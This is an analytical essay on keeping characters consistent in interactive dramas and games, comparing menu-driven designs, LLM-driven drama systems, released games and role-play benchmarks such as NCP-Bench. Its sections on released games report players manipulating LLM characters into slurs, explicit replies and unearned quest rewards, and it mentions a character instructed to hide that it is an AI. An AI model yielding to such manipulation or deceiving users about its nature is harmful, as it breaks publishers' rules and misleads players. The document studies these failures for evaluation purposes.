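Players in both games choose from a menu, so they can't ask for a ketchup recipe, invent a pregnancy or tell a character that he lives in a video game unless an author has written that option. This prevents most off-topic talk, false claims, out-of-fiction requests and attempts to skip the plot.

Players can still put some pressure on the characters. A *Versu* player can be rude or silent all evening, and some *Prom Week* players tried to "woo" the same way six times in a row. Simon can't wear Naomi down just by asking again, because repetition changes her answer only if it changes a fact that her rules use. Her resistance is real stability, since the player can push and the rules determine whether she gives way.

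The menu protects Naomi from anything that isn't on it. If someone replaced it with a text box, another program would have to translate each sentence into an act that the rules recognise. Naomi's traits wouldn't change, but she could answer a joke as though it were an insult, as Grace sometimes did. How rarely Naomi acts out of character therefore depends on the menu as well as her traits. Tests that put a language model in a scripted scene with fixed user turns have the same limitation, because the model faces only the kinds of pressure that the tester thought of.

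Versu's designers prefer a menu to a text prompt. Short calls the prompt "a lie", because it implies that players can type anything, and the game then fails to understand them. She reports that newcomers often make dozens of failed attempts and become furious. Meanwhile, writers spend hours on responses to actions that few players will try, such as touching the moon. Evans and Short add that a menu let them build a more ambitious simulation, and that players who can see their options can learn its rules and plan ahead.

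Short also admits that menus limit what a player can do, and that she feels less involved when she only clicks on choices. Stern objects more strongly in *New Interactive Drama in the Works (Part 3)*. After studying what people typed in *Façade*, he concluded that players want a dozen or more ways to react at any moment, or hundreds if nuances are counted. A menu's wording may also not sound like the player's own voice. Grand Text Auto (2004) argues that free text hides the game's limits and that characters seem more alive when they respond to the player's own words, but concedes that creating such illusions is risky.

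*Designing Natural-Language Game Conversations* (Lessard, 2016) describes a comparison that suggests both sides are partly right. Sali and colleagues tested three interfaces on the same interactive drama. Free text did best on one measure, and a menu of abstract responses did the most to make players reason about how the game worked. Players were most involved in the story when they chose from complete sentences, so a writer can restrict what players say without making them care less about the characters.

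## Language-model characters in interactive dramas and released games

A language model can reply to almost any sentence, so a game built on one doesn't need menus or recorded deflections. The author describes the characters and outlines the story, and the model generates the lines during play. This avoids most of the writing that limited *Façade*. But Grace and Trip stayed in character mainly because they could only say what Mateas and Stern had written for them, and a language model removes that constraint.

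### A station in a typhoon

*OPEN-THEATRE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit for writing and playing interactive dramas. In one example, taken from the Japanese series *Detective Conan*, a typhoon has stopped the trains and stranded a group of travellers in a station waiting room. The player takes the role of the boy detective Conan and can talk to any of them.

*Towards Enhanced Immersion and Agency for LLM-based Interactive Drama* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same story and prints its script, which is only a few pages long. Every character has a profile that holds for the whole drama. Masako, a young station attendant, knows that the station master is an impostor planning revenge, and he has threatened her into helping him. Each scene gives her a new motive. In the waiting room she is nervous because he is watching her. By the third scene she has written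 an anonymous warning to the detective Kogoro Mouri and wants to admit it, but doesn't have the courage.

Each scene also has a list of plots, the events that should happen in it. For example, the staff hand out towels, and the travellers discover that someone has cut the communication lines. The program ticks off each plot as it happens and starts the next scene when the list is complete.

To produce a line, the program gives the model the character's profile and motive, the unfinished plots, some memories and the player's latest remark. Xu and colleagues describe a player who asks Masako about her nervousness when the script calls for her to hand out towels. Nobody wrote an answer, but the script contains enough for an actress to improvise one: Masako is frightened, the man she fears is nearby, and she wants help.

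Wu and colleagues also instruct the model on how to handle players who go off topic. It must judge whether a remark belongs to the plot, merely makes sense in the situation, or would break the story. In their example, Conan tells Mouri he has heard that Mouri is a good code writer. Mouri can call him a brat and tell him to stop disturbing the adults. He can also connect the remark to the case, apparently by taking "code" to mean a cipher, and wonder whether the victim left a message. This second reply suits only that remark, unlike Grace's "Uh huh… Anyway…", so the model has to find a new connection each time.

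### One actor or many

Xu and colleagues let a drama's author choose how many models to use. In the simplest arrangement, one model writes for the entire cast. In another, a director model follows the script and gives a character a motive, and a separate actor model plays each part. In Wu and colleagues' version, the actor models never receive the script, much like the actors at the bus station, who took instructions through headphones. Xu and colleagues' own proposal keeps the director but uses one "global actor" to speak for every character, which requires fewer model calls.

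Their characters also have a memory, because a long drama produces more dialogue than the program can usefully put into each prompt. The program scores every stored memory as recency × (relevance + importance) and retrieves those with the highest scores. Relevance measures how closely a memory matches the new remark, and importance rises each time the program retrieves that memory. Recency is 1/(1 + 0.005*n*) for a line spoken *n* turns ago in the current scene, and 1/(1 + 0.25*k*) for anything from *k* scenes back. A line from 50 turns ago in the current scene therefore has the same recency, 0.8, as a line from the previous scene.

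Xu and colleagues tested this with ten simulated players, ranging from cooperative to aggressive, who played the station story and two others adapted from *Harry Potter* and *Romeo and Juliet*. A judge model, GPT-4o, scored the transcripts from 1 to 5. Where the table gives two figures, the second is with memory. Single figures are also with memory.

| Who plays the cast | Character consistency | Narrative coherence | Coordination | Seconds per turn |
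|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 3.5, 3.4 | 3.8, 4.2 | 4.4 | 16.8 |
| Director and separate actors | 4.6, 4.6 | 3.7, 4.0 | 3.4 | 40.6 |
| Director and global actor | 4.1, 4.3 | 4.0, 4.6 | 4.5 | 25.0 |

Memory made the stories more coherent but hardly changed how consistent the characters were, so forgetting was probably not why they broke character. The number of actors mattered much more. Separate actors scored higher on character consistency than the global actor, even though Xu and colleagues recommend the global actor partly because it should keep characters consistent. One possible reason is that a model with only Masako's profile can't copy the impostor's manner or reveal what he knows.

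Human ratings give less support to this explanation. Wu and colleagues had six annotators rate 60 playthroughs of the station story, half of them played by volunteers and half by simulated players. Characters with separate actors throughout averaged 3.9 for consistency. When a single model played everyone in the first scene and separate actors took over afterwards, the average was 4.1. If separate actors were always better, the mixed arrangement should have scored lower. The difference of 0.2 may be chance, since each arrangement had 20 playthroughs, but the two studies together leave it unclear whether giving each character its own actor helps.

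### Letting the player change the plot

A fixed list of plots leaves the player little influence, so Wu and colleagues added "plot-based reflection", in which the program revises the list every five turns in response to the player's actions. Each revision may alter one unfinished plot or insert one new plot, because the model otherwise rewrote too much. With reflection, ratings of the player's influence rose from 3.5 to 4.0, and ratings of how well the characters followed the player's intentions rose from 3.3 to 4.0. Character consistency was almost the same, at 4.1 with reflection and 4.0 without.

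In one good revision, Conan asks Masako whether someone in the room scares her, and the program adds a plot in which she cryptically passes on her warning. In a bad one, he says she doesn't look well and offers to help, and she secretly hands him a note about the danger during the first scene. The model that makes the revisions had read the whole script and used an event from the next scene too early. When another player asked whether anyone liked tennis, the program added a tennis court to the station, though the story has none.

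Even in the good revision, a single sympathetic question brings a woman too frightened to speak close to confessing. The character may have been persuaded, or the model may simply be complying with the player. A rating for following the player's intentions rewards both, although only persuasion is in character.

Wu and colleagues designed their simulated players to be difficult. One is grumpy, one keeps asking about other characters from the series, and one invites everybody for walks in terrible weather. Characters scored slightly higher for attractiveness with these players than with human players (4.0 against 3.8), but the story's pace scored lower (4.1 against 4.5). The comparison does not include character consistency, which would show whether difficult players made the characters break role.

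### A narrator who can refuse

*HAMLET* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also automates the script. Given a short topic, such as a murder among the guests at a house, several models write profiles, props and a series of goals, working backwards from the ending. During the performance, a narrator model decides whether to allow each physical action. It lets a player reach for a "knife" because there is a dagger in the scene, but it rejects attempts to use a rifle that isn't there or to fly. A separate benchmark, NCP-Bench, tests whether a model narrator keeps its own facts consistent.

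Another model, the advancer, gives characters instructions when the story stalls. Without it, the share of tasks completed fell from 100 to 68.1 per cent. Even characters with good profiles and their own goals evidently need a drama manager to bring the story to its end.

Each HAMLET character has a small model that decides whether to answer quickly, answer slowly or stay silent. General models were poor at choosing silence. GPT-4o scored 0.328 on those cases, compared with 0.711 for the specialised model.

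Jiang and colleagues rank language models by how often a judge model prefers their performances to a baseline. Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning scored highest of the models they tried, at 79.45, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, at 34.67. The judge's ratings had a .79 correlation with human ratings, which is good for this kind of scoring. But the ranking doesn't show which model holds a persona best, because its character score combines consistency with emotional expressiveness and moving the story forward. A model that makes every character emotional and eager to drive the plot might outscore one that plays a shy character correctly.

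### What the newer systems lack

Most of the older ideas reappear in some form. The lists of plots resemble Weyhrauch's plot points, and the advancer serves the same purpose as his hints. HAMLET's narrator intervenes the way the Mimesis planner did when it jammed a reactor dial, and plot-based reflection accommodates the player by changing the story.

The newer systems mostly lack the checks that earlier ones made. Young and Riedl's planner recorded what each later step required, so it would have detected that the second scene still needed Masako's note. Wu and colleagues' program prompts a model for a suitable plot and relies on the model to identify the conflict. Weyhrauch's system searched ahead and scored possible stories, which none of the three newer systems does.

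The characters also lack the explicit limits that Wolf's behaviours and Naomi's weighted rules provided. Masako's motive is a sentence in a prompt, and nobody can predict what would outweigh it. Xu and colleagues' software lets a developer inspect each character's current motive and memories. This helps the developer find a wrong instruction, but it does not explain why the model ignored a correct one.

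### Darth Vader joins *Fortnite*

On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added Darth Vader to its online shooter *Fortnite* as a companion whom players could recruit and talk to. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote his replies, and a synthetic version of the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the year before, spoke them. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* describes the first day. Some of the replies suited the character well. A player who claimed to have asked whether he spoke Spanish got the answer "A useful tongue for smugglers and spice-traders".

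Other players immediately tried to make him say things he shouldn't. Robots Over Dinosaurs' *Fortnite’s AI Darth Vader Has Only Been Live For An Hour* reports that a streamer swore while asking him about some food. Vader repeated the question, including the obscenity, and then told the streamer, "Such vulgarity does not become you". PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) describes other clips in which he made offensive remarks about gay people.

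Epic told reporters that it had changed the game within 30 minutes of Vader's swearing, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. It made a second correction after a clip appeared to show Vader using an anti-gay slur, and said he had been answering a prompt about carcinogens. Epic didn't say in either announcement whether it had changed Vader's instructions, added words to a filter or done something else, so outsiders can't tell whether either fix affects more than those particular replies.

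Epic also designed Vader to leave the squad if a player keeps trying to make him break the rules, and the player can't recruit him again in that session. Trip did much the same to guests who went too far. This is a good way to enforce a policy because refusing to tolerate insolence is in character for a Sith lord.

In 2026 Epic Games gave people who build games inside *Fortnite* a tool for creating similar characters (Epic Games, 2026). New rules forbid personas designed to give medical guidance or to act as romantic partners. The rules apply to what creators design, so players can still ask a blacksmith character about their own medication.

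### Ryza and the villagers

In August 2026, the Japanese company SpiralAI released a chat game in which players talk to Ryza, the heroine of the *Atelier Ryza* role-playing games. Zotomayor (2026), in *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players*, reports that some players worded their messages to get past the game's restrictions, and Ryza then gave explicit, harmful or out-of-character replies. Other players copied voice clips and artwork from the game's files.

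SpiralAI responded that its terms of service forbid both practices and that it would work with the authorities in serious cases. Zotomayor mentions no change to the game. A warning may discourage some players, but it doesn't make Ryza more stable with those who ignore it.

In *Where Winds Meet*, players' manipulation of characters affected quest rewards as well as dialogue. Most of the game's characters follow written scripts, and only a marked group run on a language model (All Things How). GosuGamers' *Where Winds Meet players outsmart AI NPCs to easily get sidequest rewards* describes players coaxing these characters into handing over the reward for a quest the player hadn't done. A few days after the launch, the developer, Everstone Studio, promised in general terms to work on the areas where the game had fallen short (Where Winds Meet's *Hearts Unite as the Winds Meet* (2025)).

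It is safer for the game to check that the parcel arrived before it gives the reward, whatever the villager believes. Making him more convincing would not fully solve the problem, because a good-natured man might believe a friend who claims to have delivered a parcel, and thank her, while staying in character.

The game's reviewers had little chance to find the problem. Wccftech's *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game’s Best Feature* (2025) reports that the characters only repeated some set lines in the pre-release version and worked properly after the game's public release.

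### Staying in role and staying within the rules

Ryza's explicit replies were out of character and broke SpiralAI's rules. A reply can also fail in only one of these ways.

| | Within the publisher's rules | Against the publisher's rules |
|---|---|---|
| In character | Vader recommends Spanish for dealing with smugglers | Vader repeats an obscenity in order to condemn it |
| Out of character | Regina announces that she is an AI language model | Ryza gives explicit replies |

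Vader's swearing is the most instructive case. He quoted the obscenity with contempt and then rebuked the speaker, which suits his character very well, though a strict scorer might object to the obscenity itself because the Vader of the films doesn't talk like that. Epic still had good reason to block it, since many children play the game. Making the model a better actor wouldn't have helped and could have made things worse, because a villain played convincingly would say many cruel things.

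A filter can enforce a rule perfectly and still ruin the scene, for instance by replacing Vader's line with a notice about community standards. A model can do the reverse, saying something hateful in flawless style. A single score for good behaviour would hide this difference. Scoring only how well a model keeps its role would give the hateful line full marks, while scoring only safety would give full marks to the notice.

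Filters also complicate any comparison between a test and a released game. Epic used both instructions to the model and filters. If the model writes a slur and a filter removes it before anyone hears it, the character appears stable to players, but a researcher testing the same model without the filter would see the slur. A forecast for the released game therefore has to include the filter.

Nobody can tell from the clips how often any of this happened, because people share the replies that shock or amuse them. About 10 million players engaged with Vader, according to WN Hub's *Tim Sweeney refutes allegations that insiders at Epic have criticized Disney* (2025). Disney said that the game would not store recordings or transcripts of the conversations, so nobody can count the cases afterward.

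At that scale, even rare failures are certain to happen. If one player in a thousand drew out a forbidden reply, that would be 10,000 of Vader's players. Xu and colleagues' ten simulated players, each playing three stories once, would have had about a 3 per cent chance of getting at least one. Real players also tell each other what works, which makes a rare failure more common.

### Do players prefer them?

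*The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 130 players, mostly in their early twenties. Each played a first-year student organising a campus festival. Half, chosen at random, typed freely to characters run by GPT-4.1-mini, while the rest picked from prewritten options and got prewritten replies. Everyone completed the same seven tasks in the same order, from small talk to persuading someone to approve a budget, and answered questions on a seven-point scale.

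The players with language-model characters found the game more demanding in every task, by an average of 0.79 points (95 per cent interval 0.53 to 1.04), but did not enjoy it more. Their ratings after the whole game are below. The differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant.

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Written characters, menu | Language-model characters, free text |
|---|---|---|
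| Effort of expressing oneself | 3.60 | 4.75 |
| Uncertainty about getting the right response | 3.46 | 4.17 |
| Autonomy | 5.07 | 5.74 |
| Ease of use | 6.10 | 5.41 |
| Trust in the characters | 5.85 | 5.47 |
| Sense of a real, responsive character | 5.40 | 5.48 |
| Overall experience | 5.82 | 5.65 |

Players felt freer, as defenders of free text would predict, but the characters hardly seemed more real to them. The difference in enjoyment, rated after each task, was −0.03 points (interval −0.30 to 0.23), so any average gain from the language model was probably less than a quarter of a point. Hsu and colleagues conclude that greater autonomy improved the experience while lower trust and ease of use made it worse. That explanation is plausible, but players rated all these things in the same questionnaire, and those who enjoyed the game may have rated everything about it more highly.

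The experiment can't show how much of the extra effort came from the language model, because the two groups differed both in how they entered their remarks and in where the replies came from. The pattern across tasks suggests that typing mattered a lot. The gap was widest when players had to describe a promotional picture, at 5.14 against 3.04, and narrowest when they had to work out where a lost key was, at 5.57 against 5.20. A menu saves players much of the work of composing a description, but both groups had to think hard to locate the key. A third group that chose from a menu and got replies from the model would help separate the two causes.

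Hsu and colleagues also did not measure whether the characters stayed in role. The character in the friendship task had instructions never to mention AI or the rules of the game. If a player had sincerely asked whether the character was a person, it would have had to dodge the question, and that response would pass most persona tests. With each reply, the same model also set how much the character's liking for the player changed. Liking started at 20, could rise by up to 15 a turn and had to reach 100. Six sufficiently charming messages would therefore win the friendship, with no separate check on whether the player had earned it. Players of *Where Winds Meet* could similarly talk villagers into giving up their rewards.

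These results all come from one session with an unfinished game and a small model, and players may get used to typing. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, find that evidence on systems that adapt to players over a long period is still much weaker than evidence on programs that play games. In both groups of Hsu and colleagues' study, the task that most people wanted to play again was moving boxes together with a character. Players with the language model also called this task unsuitable for free conversation more often than any other.

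## NCP-Bench: one hundred film plots and an adversarial player

Most researchers who build language-model characters test them on their own stories with their own rating scales, so the results aren't comparable. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026), a survey of this work, counts 33 papers that report problems with evaluation, such as small samples and the lack of a common benchmark. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes NCP-Bench, which tests every model on the same hundred film plots. The model being tested narrates the plot, and a second model plays one of the film's characters and tries to break the story. NCP stands for "narrative commitment preservation", which means keeping to the facts a story has established and the events its author requires.

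### From a synopsis to a set of rules

Ma and colleagues chose 100 films across 18 genres and assigned the player one character in each. A series of prompts turned each film's synopsis into three lists, which human experts checked and corrected.

The first list is a fact ledger, with about 17 entries for an average film. It records what is true when the story opens, including what the player's character doesn't yet know. The second is a reference plot of about 15 steps, each with an event that starts it and a lasting change that completes it.

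The third list contains about 12 commitments of three kinds. An invariant must stay true during part of the story, such as the player remaining undercover until someone exposes him. An ordering commitment puts one event before another, such as an alliance before a betrayal. An achievement is something the player must accomplish, such as obtaining the evidence.

The narrator's prompt includes all the commitments, the current ledger and the current plot step at every turn, so the narrator doesn't have to remember them. The player sees only the conversation. It is instructed to act as a difficult person, who may be suspicious, impatient or mischievous, and not to use knowledge of the film. Gemini 2.5 Flash is both the player and the judge.

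### One turn of *Iron Man*

Ma and colleagues illustrate the checks with a made-up failure. The player is Tony Stark, at a weapons demonstration in Afghanistan. In the film, militants capture him and force him to work for them, and he secretly builds a suit of armour in their workshop. According to the ledger, he hasn't started the armour, and an ordering commitment requires the forced labour to come before it. The player types that he activates his armour and flies away, and the narrator describes him soaring into the night.

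One call to the judge model drafts the changes this reply would make to the ledger, such as recording that Stark is in the air. Another call compares the reply with the ledger, the commitments and the player's own words. It finds that Stark is wearing a suit he hasn't begun to build and has skipped the captivity that should come first. Since judge models sometimes raise false alarms, a further call reviews the finding using a stricter standard of evidence. It confirms both conflicts, so the program discards the drafted changes and the run ends.

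Suppose the narrator had instead written that Stark slaps his chest, finds only a tie, and gets a puzzled look from a general. That reply would pass because it contradicts nothing, skips nothing, and acknowledges what the player tried to do. A narrator may block an action, as the older planners did when they intervened, but it may not ignore one. After such a reply, the program would update the ledger, determine that the current plot step is still incomplete, check whether any commitment has been met, and prompt the player for another move. A run ends at the first confirmed conflict, when the player has accomplished every achievement, or after 100 turns.

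The illustration breaks the benchmark's rule that the player may know only what the character knows. Nobody at the demonstration has heard of the armour, so a player limited to Stark's knowledge could not have asked for it. Gemini has surely read about *Iron Man* and may have made similar mistakes in the real runs, but Ma and colleagues don't report how often.

### Six narrators

Each model narrated all 100 films once. The last three columns show the share of runs with each kind of conflict, and they can add up to more than 100 per cent because one reply can contain more than one kind.

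| Narrator | Average turns | Plot completed | Fact conflict | Commitment conflict | Player's action ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 66% | 54% | 11% |

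GPT-5.2 did best, but only 42 of its 100 stories were still going after 20 turns. Of all 600 runs, 21 reached turn 100 without a conflict, and very few completed every achievement.

Surprisingly, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, outlasted four much newer ones, so survival must depend on something besides general ability. One possibility is that a model that writes more plainly adds fewer new details to each reply and so has fewer chances to contradict itself.

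GPT-5.2's runs were also twice as long as DeepSeek-V3.2's but covered less of the plot. In a story of 15 steps, GPT-5.2 completed about one and a half and DeepSeek-V3.2 about two and a third. Ma and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 proceeds more cautiously. Caution helps in this test because every new event can contradict the ledger or skip a required step. On *Iron Man*, GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns and completed one plot step out of 13, while none of the other five models got past turn 4.

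GPT-5.2 is the narrator least likely to break a run on a given turn, but DeepSeek-V3.2 gets through more of the story for each run it breaks. A narrator can raise its survival rate by stalling, although its prompt makes advancing the current plot step its highest priority.

A person can avoid the trade-off. In a pilot, a human author narrated *Iron Man* for the adversarial player and completed all 13 steps in 19 turns without a conflict. In another session, the same person aimed only to last and reached turn 100 with five steps completed. These sessions show that the rules can be met, but with only one person and one film, they don't show how well most people would do.

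### What 42 per cent at 20 turns implies

If the risk *p* of a conflict were the same on every turn, then (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.42, which makes *p* about 4.2 per cent. The chance of surviving 100 turns would be 0.42⁵, or 1.3 per cent, and the average run would last (1 − 0.42⁵)/*p*, or about 23 turns. GPT-5.2's actual average was 32.9 turns.

Its 100 runs took 3,292 turns altogether. At most 2,000 of these fell within the first 20 turns of each run, so the 42 runs that survived past turn 20 lasted at least 1,292 more turns in total, or about 31 each. If the risk per turn had stayed constant, they would have lasted only about 23 more each. Runs that got past turn 20 were therefore safer from then on than the early losses would suggest.

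Either some stories are easier than others, or the risk falls as a story goes on. The first explanation alone could produce these figures. If 55 per cent of stories carried a risk of 12 per cent per turn and the rest a risk of 1 per cent, 41 per cent would survive 20 turns and the average run would last 33 turns. No story in the set would then have a risk of 4.2 per cent. Ma and colleagues ran each film only once per model, so their averages can't show which explanation is right. If the same films kept failing early in repeated runs, differences between the stories would be the cause.

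### A friendlier player and a better memory

Ma and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with a cooperative player who stays in character and follows the story. In a separate test, they kept the adversarial player and added HiAgent, a memory system that summarizes earlier parts of a task. They used GPT-5.4-mini as the judge for all three versions below. They report the share of runs with each kind of conflict, but longer runs have more chances to fail, so the table converts their figures into conflicts per 100 turns.

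| GPT-4o-mini with | Average turns | Runs without conflict | Fact conflicts | Commitment conflicts | Player's action ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial player | 22.2 | 5 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Cooperative player | 46.1 | 19 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial player, HiAgent memory | 30.1 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The share of runs with a fact conflict fell only from 60 to 56 per cent when the player became cooperative. Ma and colleagues conclude that the core difficulty remains whatever the player intends. Their conclusion is supported by the 81 of 100 cooperative runs that still ended in a conflict of some kind. But those runs took twice as long to fail as adversarial runs, and the risk of any conflict fell from about 4.3 to 1.8 per cent per turn. Both players are models, so neither rate is an estimate for real people.

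With memory, the narrator kept to the plot better but ignored the player's actions more often. Runs with a commitment conflict fell from 26 to 4, while runs with an ignored action rose from 13 to 38. Ma and colleagues suspect that the summaries leave out the details of what the player did.

The NCP-Bench paper gives several possible reasons why models fail this test. One is that a model has to reconstruct the state of the world from the conversation at every turn, but this is hard to reconcile with the paper's own set-up, in which the narrator's prompt includes the ledger. Another is that models give way to players who assert something false, which fits the difference between the two players better.

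In *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models give way to players. They had 22 models referee a horror role-playing game and decide whether an action needed a dice roll. On average, the models decided wrongly 3.6 per cent of the time when players plainly stated what they were trying to do, and 17.1 per cent of the time when players added a spurious reason, such as "Since the bricks have rough edges, I can climb up without difficulty". Nearly all the errors favoured the player. Newer models were not reliably firmer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did worse overall than GPT-5, although GPT-5.5 did better than both.

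### How far to trust the judges

Ma and colleagues repeated the adversarial test of GPT-4o-mini with three different judges. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 found fact conflicts in 60, 64 and 67 per cent of runs. They differed more on commitment conflicts, which they found in 26, 32 and 41 per cent. The first two judges each found five runs without any conflict, while GPT-5.2 found a conflict in every run.

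The paper reports correlations of .96 to .99 between the judges but doesn't specify what was correlated. Correlating the judges' six summary figures, such as the rate of fact conflicts and the number of conflict-free runs, gives almost the same values. If Ma and colleagues did this, the correlations mostly reflect that every judge found fact conflicts common and conflict-free runs rare. The comparison also covered only one narrator, so it can't show whether a different judge would rank the six models differently.

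Human experts reviewed the final results of 100 GPT-4o-mini runs and disputed only four, all of them fact conflicts. This false-alarm rate is low, but it would matter for a much better narrator. Four false alarms in about 2,480 turns is 0.16 per cent per turn, and at that rate the judge would wrongly fail a perfect narrator in about 15 per cent of 100-turn runs. The review also provides little evidence about contradictions that the judge missed earlier in a run.

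### Facts and persona

The narrator speaks for every character except the player's, but the judges check its replies only against the facts, the plot and the player's actions. In a run based on *Alien*, the ledger placed the captain, Dallas, on the bridge of his ship. The narrator put him in a doorway without explaining how he got there, and added, "He's not on the bridge." His personality may still have been consistent. If he had stayed on the bridge but told jokes while the creature hunted his crew, the run could have continued, because the ledger records lasting states and knowledge, not temperament.

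A line can fail even when it fits the character, if it comes too early. Early in a run of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, the narrator used Indiana Jones's line "Snakes... why'd it have to be snakes?" This counted as a failure because the specification reserved his fear of snakes for a later scene.

Some of the facts belong to a persona, which includes what a character knows and has lived through, so a stable persona requires keeping those facts consistent. In *Zombieland*, the player's character, Tallahassee, had not yet met a man called Columbus, but the narrator described the two as having driven together for days. A model playing Tallahassee that made the same mistake would give him a friendship he never had. In another film, the narrator described an inflated raft as deflated, which also ended the run but had nothing to do with anyone's persona. A low score on NCP-Bench is therefore a reason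 to doubt that a model could keep a character's history consistent, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the character's values and manner stay stable.

Ma and colleagues allow for characters who lie. They warn in the prompt for updating the ledger that a character's statement is not automatically a fact, so a smuggler could deny having seen the harbour without changing the record of where she has been. *Classic AI Scaffolding for LLM Social Agents* (2026) also separates canon, the record of what is true in the world, from what characters misremember or conceal.

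The distinction is harder to apply in a detective game, where suspects are supposed to lie. *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026) counts an invented claim as an error if it contradicts the authored story or creates a clue that the player can't investigate. For example, a suspect might claim to live in an apartment block when the game's author gave him a house. A guilty man might well lie about where he lives, though, so the author has to decide which facts a suspect may lie about. Without extra controls, 17.8 per cent of the language model's replies contained a serious error.

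*Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to testing a persona. One model asks another misleading or emotional questions over several turns, and a third judges whether the model being questioned stayed in its role.

### Newer models

The six narrators date from early 2026 or before, and their developers have since released stronger models. The closest test of newer models is WSE-bench, from *When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which 12 models continued stories for 20 steps. A model's consistency score is the estimated share of its stories still free of contradiction, averaged over the 20 steps. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.0. If GPT-5.2's risk on NCP-Bench had been constant over its first 20 turns, it would have scored about 65 on the same scale.

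The improvement may come more from the player than from the model. In WSE-bench, the player picks from options the narrator has written, in an order fixed beforehand, so he can't make claims of his own, such as that he owns a suit of armour. The stories also have no required plot. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on NCP-Bench would show how much of the improvement comes from the model.

WSE-bench also supports the idea of a trade-off between caution and progress. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the most consistent models, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's stories developed the most but contradicted themselves more often. Among the six strongest recent models, 56 per cent of first contradictions came after step 10, so a test half as long would have missed most of them.

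Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Agent*, object that WSE-bench takes its facts from the model's own story and relies entirely on judge models. In their test, a program stores the state of the world, the model has to update it as events happen, and other programs check whether each event had the causes it needed. Eight recent models met an average of 68 per cent of these causal requirements when the researchers supplied the world's objects and rules, and 36 per cent when the models had to build everything but the map. Newer models evidently still let events happen without the earlier events they depend on, the same mistake as having Stark fly off before his capture.

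A program can also enforce the facts. Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM*, give every action preconditions, as Young and Riedl's planner did, and the program rejects any action whose preconditions aren't met. Stark could then take off only if the program's list of facts included a finished suit. But when a player types something the author didn't foresee, a language model writes the new action and its preconditions. If the model omits the requirement for a finished suit, the program would still let Stark take off without one.

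## Role-play benchmarks: who plays the user, and whose conversation is continued

In NCP-Bench, the player reacted to whatever the narrator wrote, so no two stories ran the same way. Most benchmarks for single characters instead give every model the same conversation to continue, or at least the same user lines to answer, because identical conditions seem fairer. In real use, though, a model continues a conversation it helped write.

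A researcher can test how well a model plays a cheerful innkeeper who never gives credit in three main ways. In a fixed dialogue, the earlier turns are already written. A guest has asked twice for a free room, the innkeeper has joked her way out of it both times, and the model writes only her next line. With a scripted interrogator, the model writes all her lines, but the guest follows a plan. He asks for credit, then claims that she promised it yesterday, then weeps. A simulated user is free to say anything, so he may never mention money.

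| Design | Who writes the guest's lines | Who writes her earlier lines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dialogue | Someone else, in advance | Someone else, in advance | The model inherits a performance it didn't give |
| Scripted interrogator | The researcher, or a model with a plan | The tested model | She faces only the pressure in the plan |
| Simulated user | A model imitating a person | The tested model | The guest may not behave like a person |

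Some tests, such as *RMTBench* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), fall in between. *RMTBench* scripts the user's side of conversations with 80 characters in advance and has the tested model write every reply. The scripted user can't react to those replies, so if the model plays an innkeeper who hands over a key at once, the guest's next line may still beg her for a room.

### Inheriting someone else's lines

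In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much inherited lines affect a score. They wrote two new versions of the character's lines in five real role-play conversations, one specific and responsive, the other generic and repetitive. They kept the user's lines and the events of the story the same. Four models then wrote the character's next line at 20 points in each conversation, and a judge model scored the results from 1 to 5.

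The models averaged 4.64 after the good lines and 4.30 after the weak ones. The reference replies to the original conversations averaged 4.43, so the good lines raised scores by about 0.21 and the weak lines lowered them by about 0.13. The gap of about a third of a point between good and weak lines is more reliable than these two figures, because it compares each model with itself, while they compare all four models with the same reference replies. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 above the reference even after weak lines, presumably because it wrote better than whatever had produced the reference.

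The judge might have scored some replies higher just because they followed better conversations. To check this, Zhu and colleagues had it score each reply again after the other version of the history. On average, the same reply scored 0.16 lower after good lines than after weak ones, so the judge gave no bonus for a good conversation. The difference came from the replies themselves, because a model that is given ten flat lines from the innkeeper tends to write another flat one.

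Zhu and colleagues write *Q*(*c* | *H*) for the quality of a model *c* given a history *H*. In real use, *H* consists of the model's own earlier lines and the user's responses to them, so the quality that matters to users is the average of *Q*(*c* | *H*) over the conversations that *c* tends to produce.

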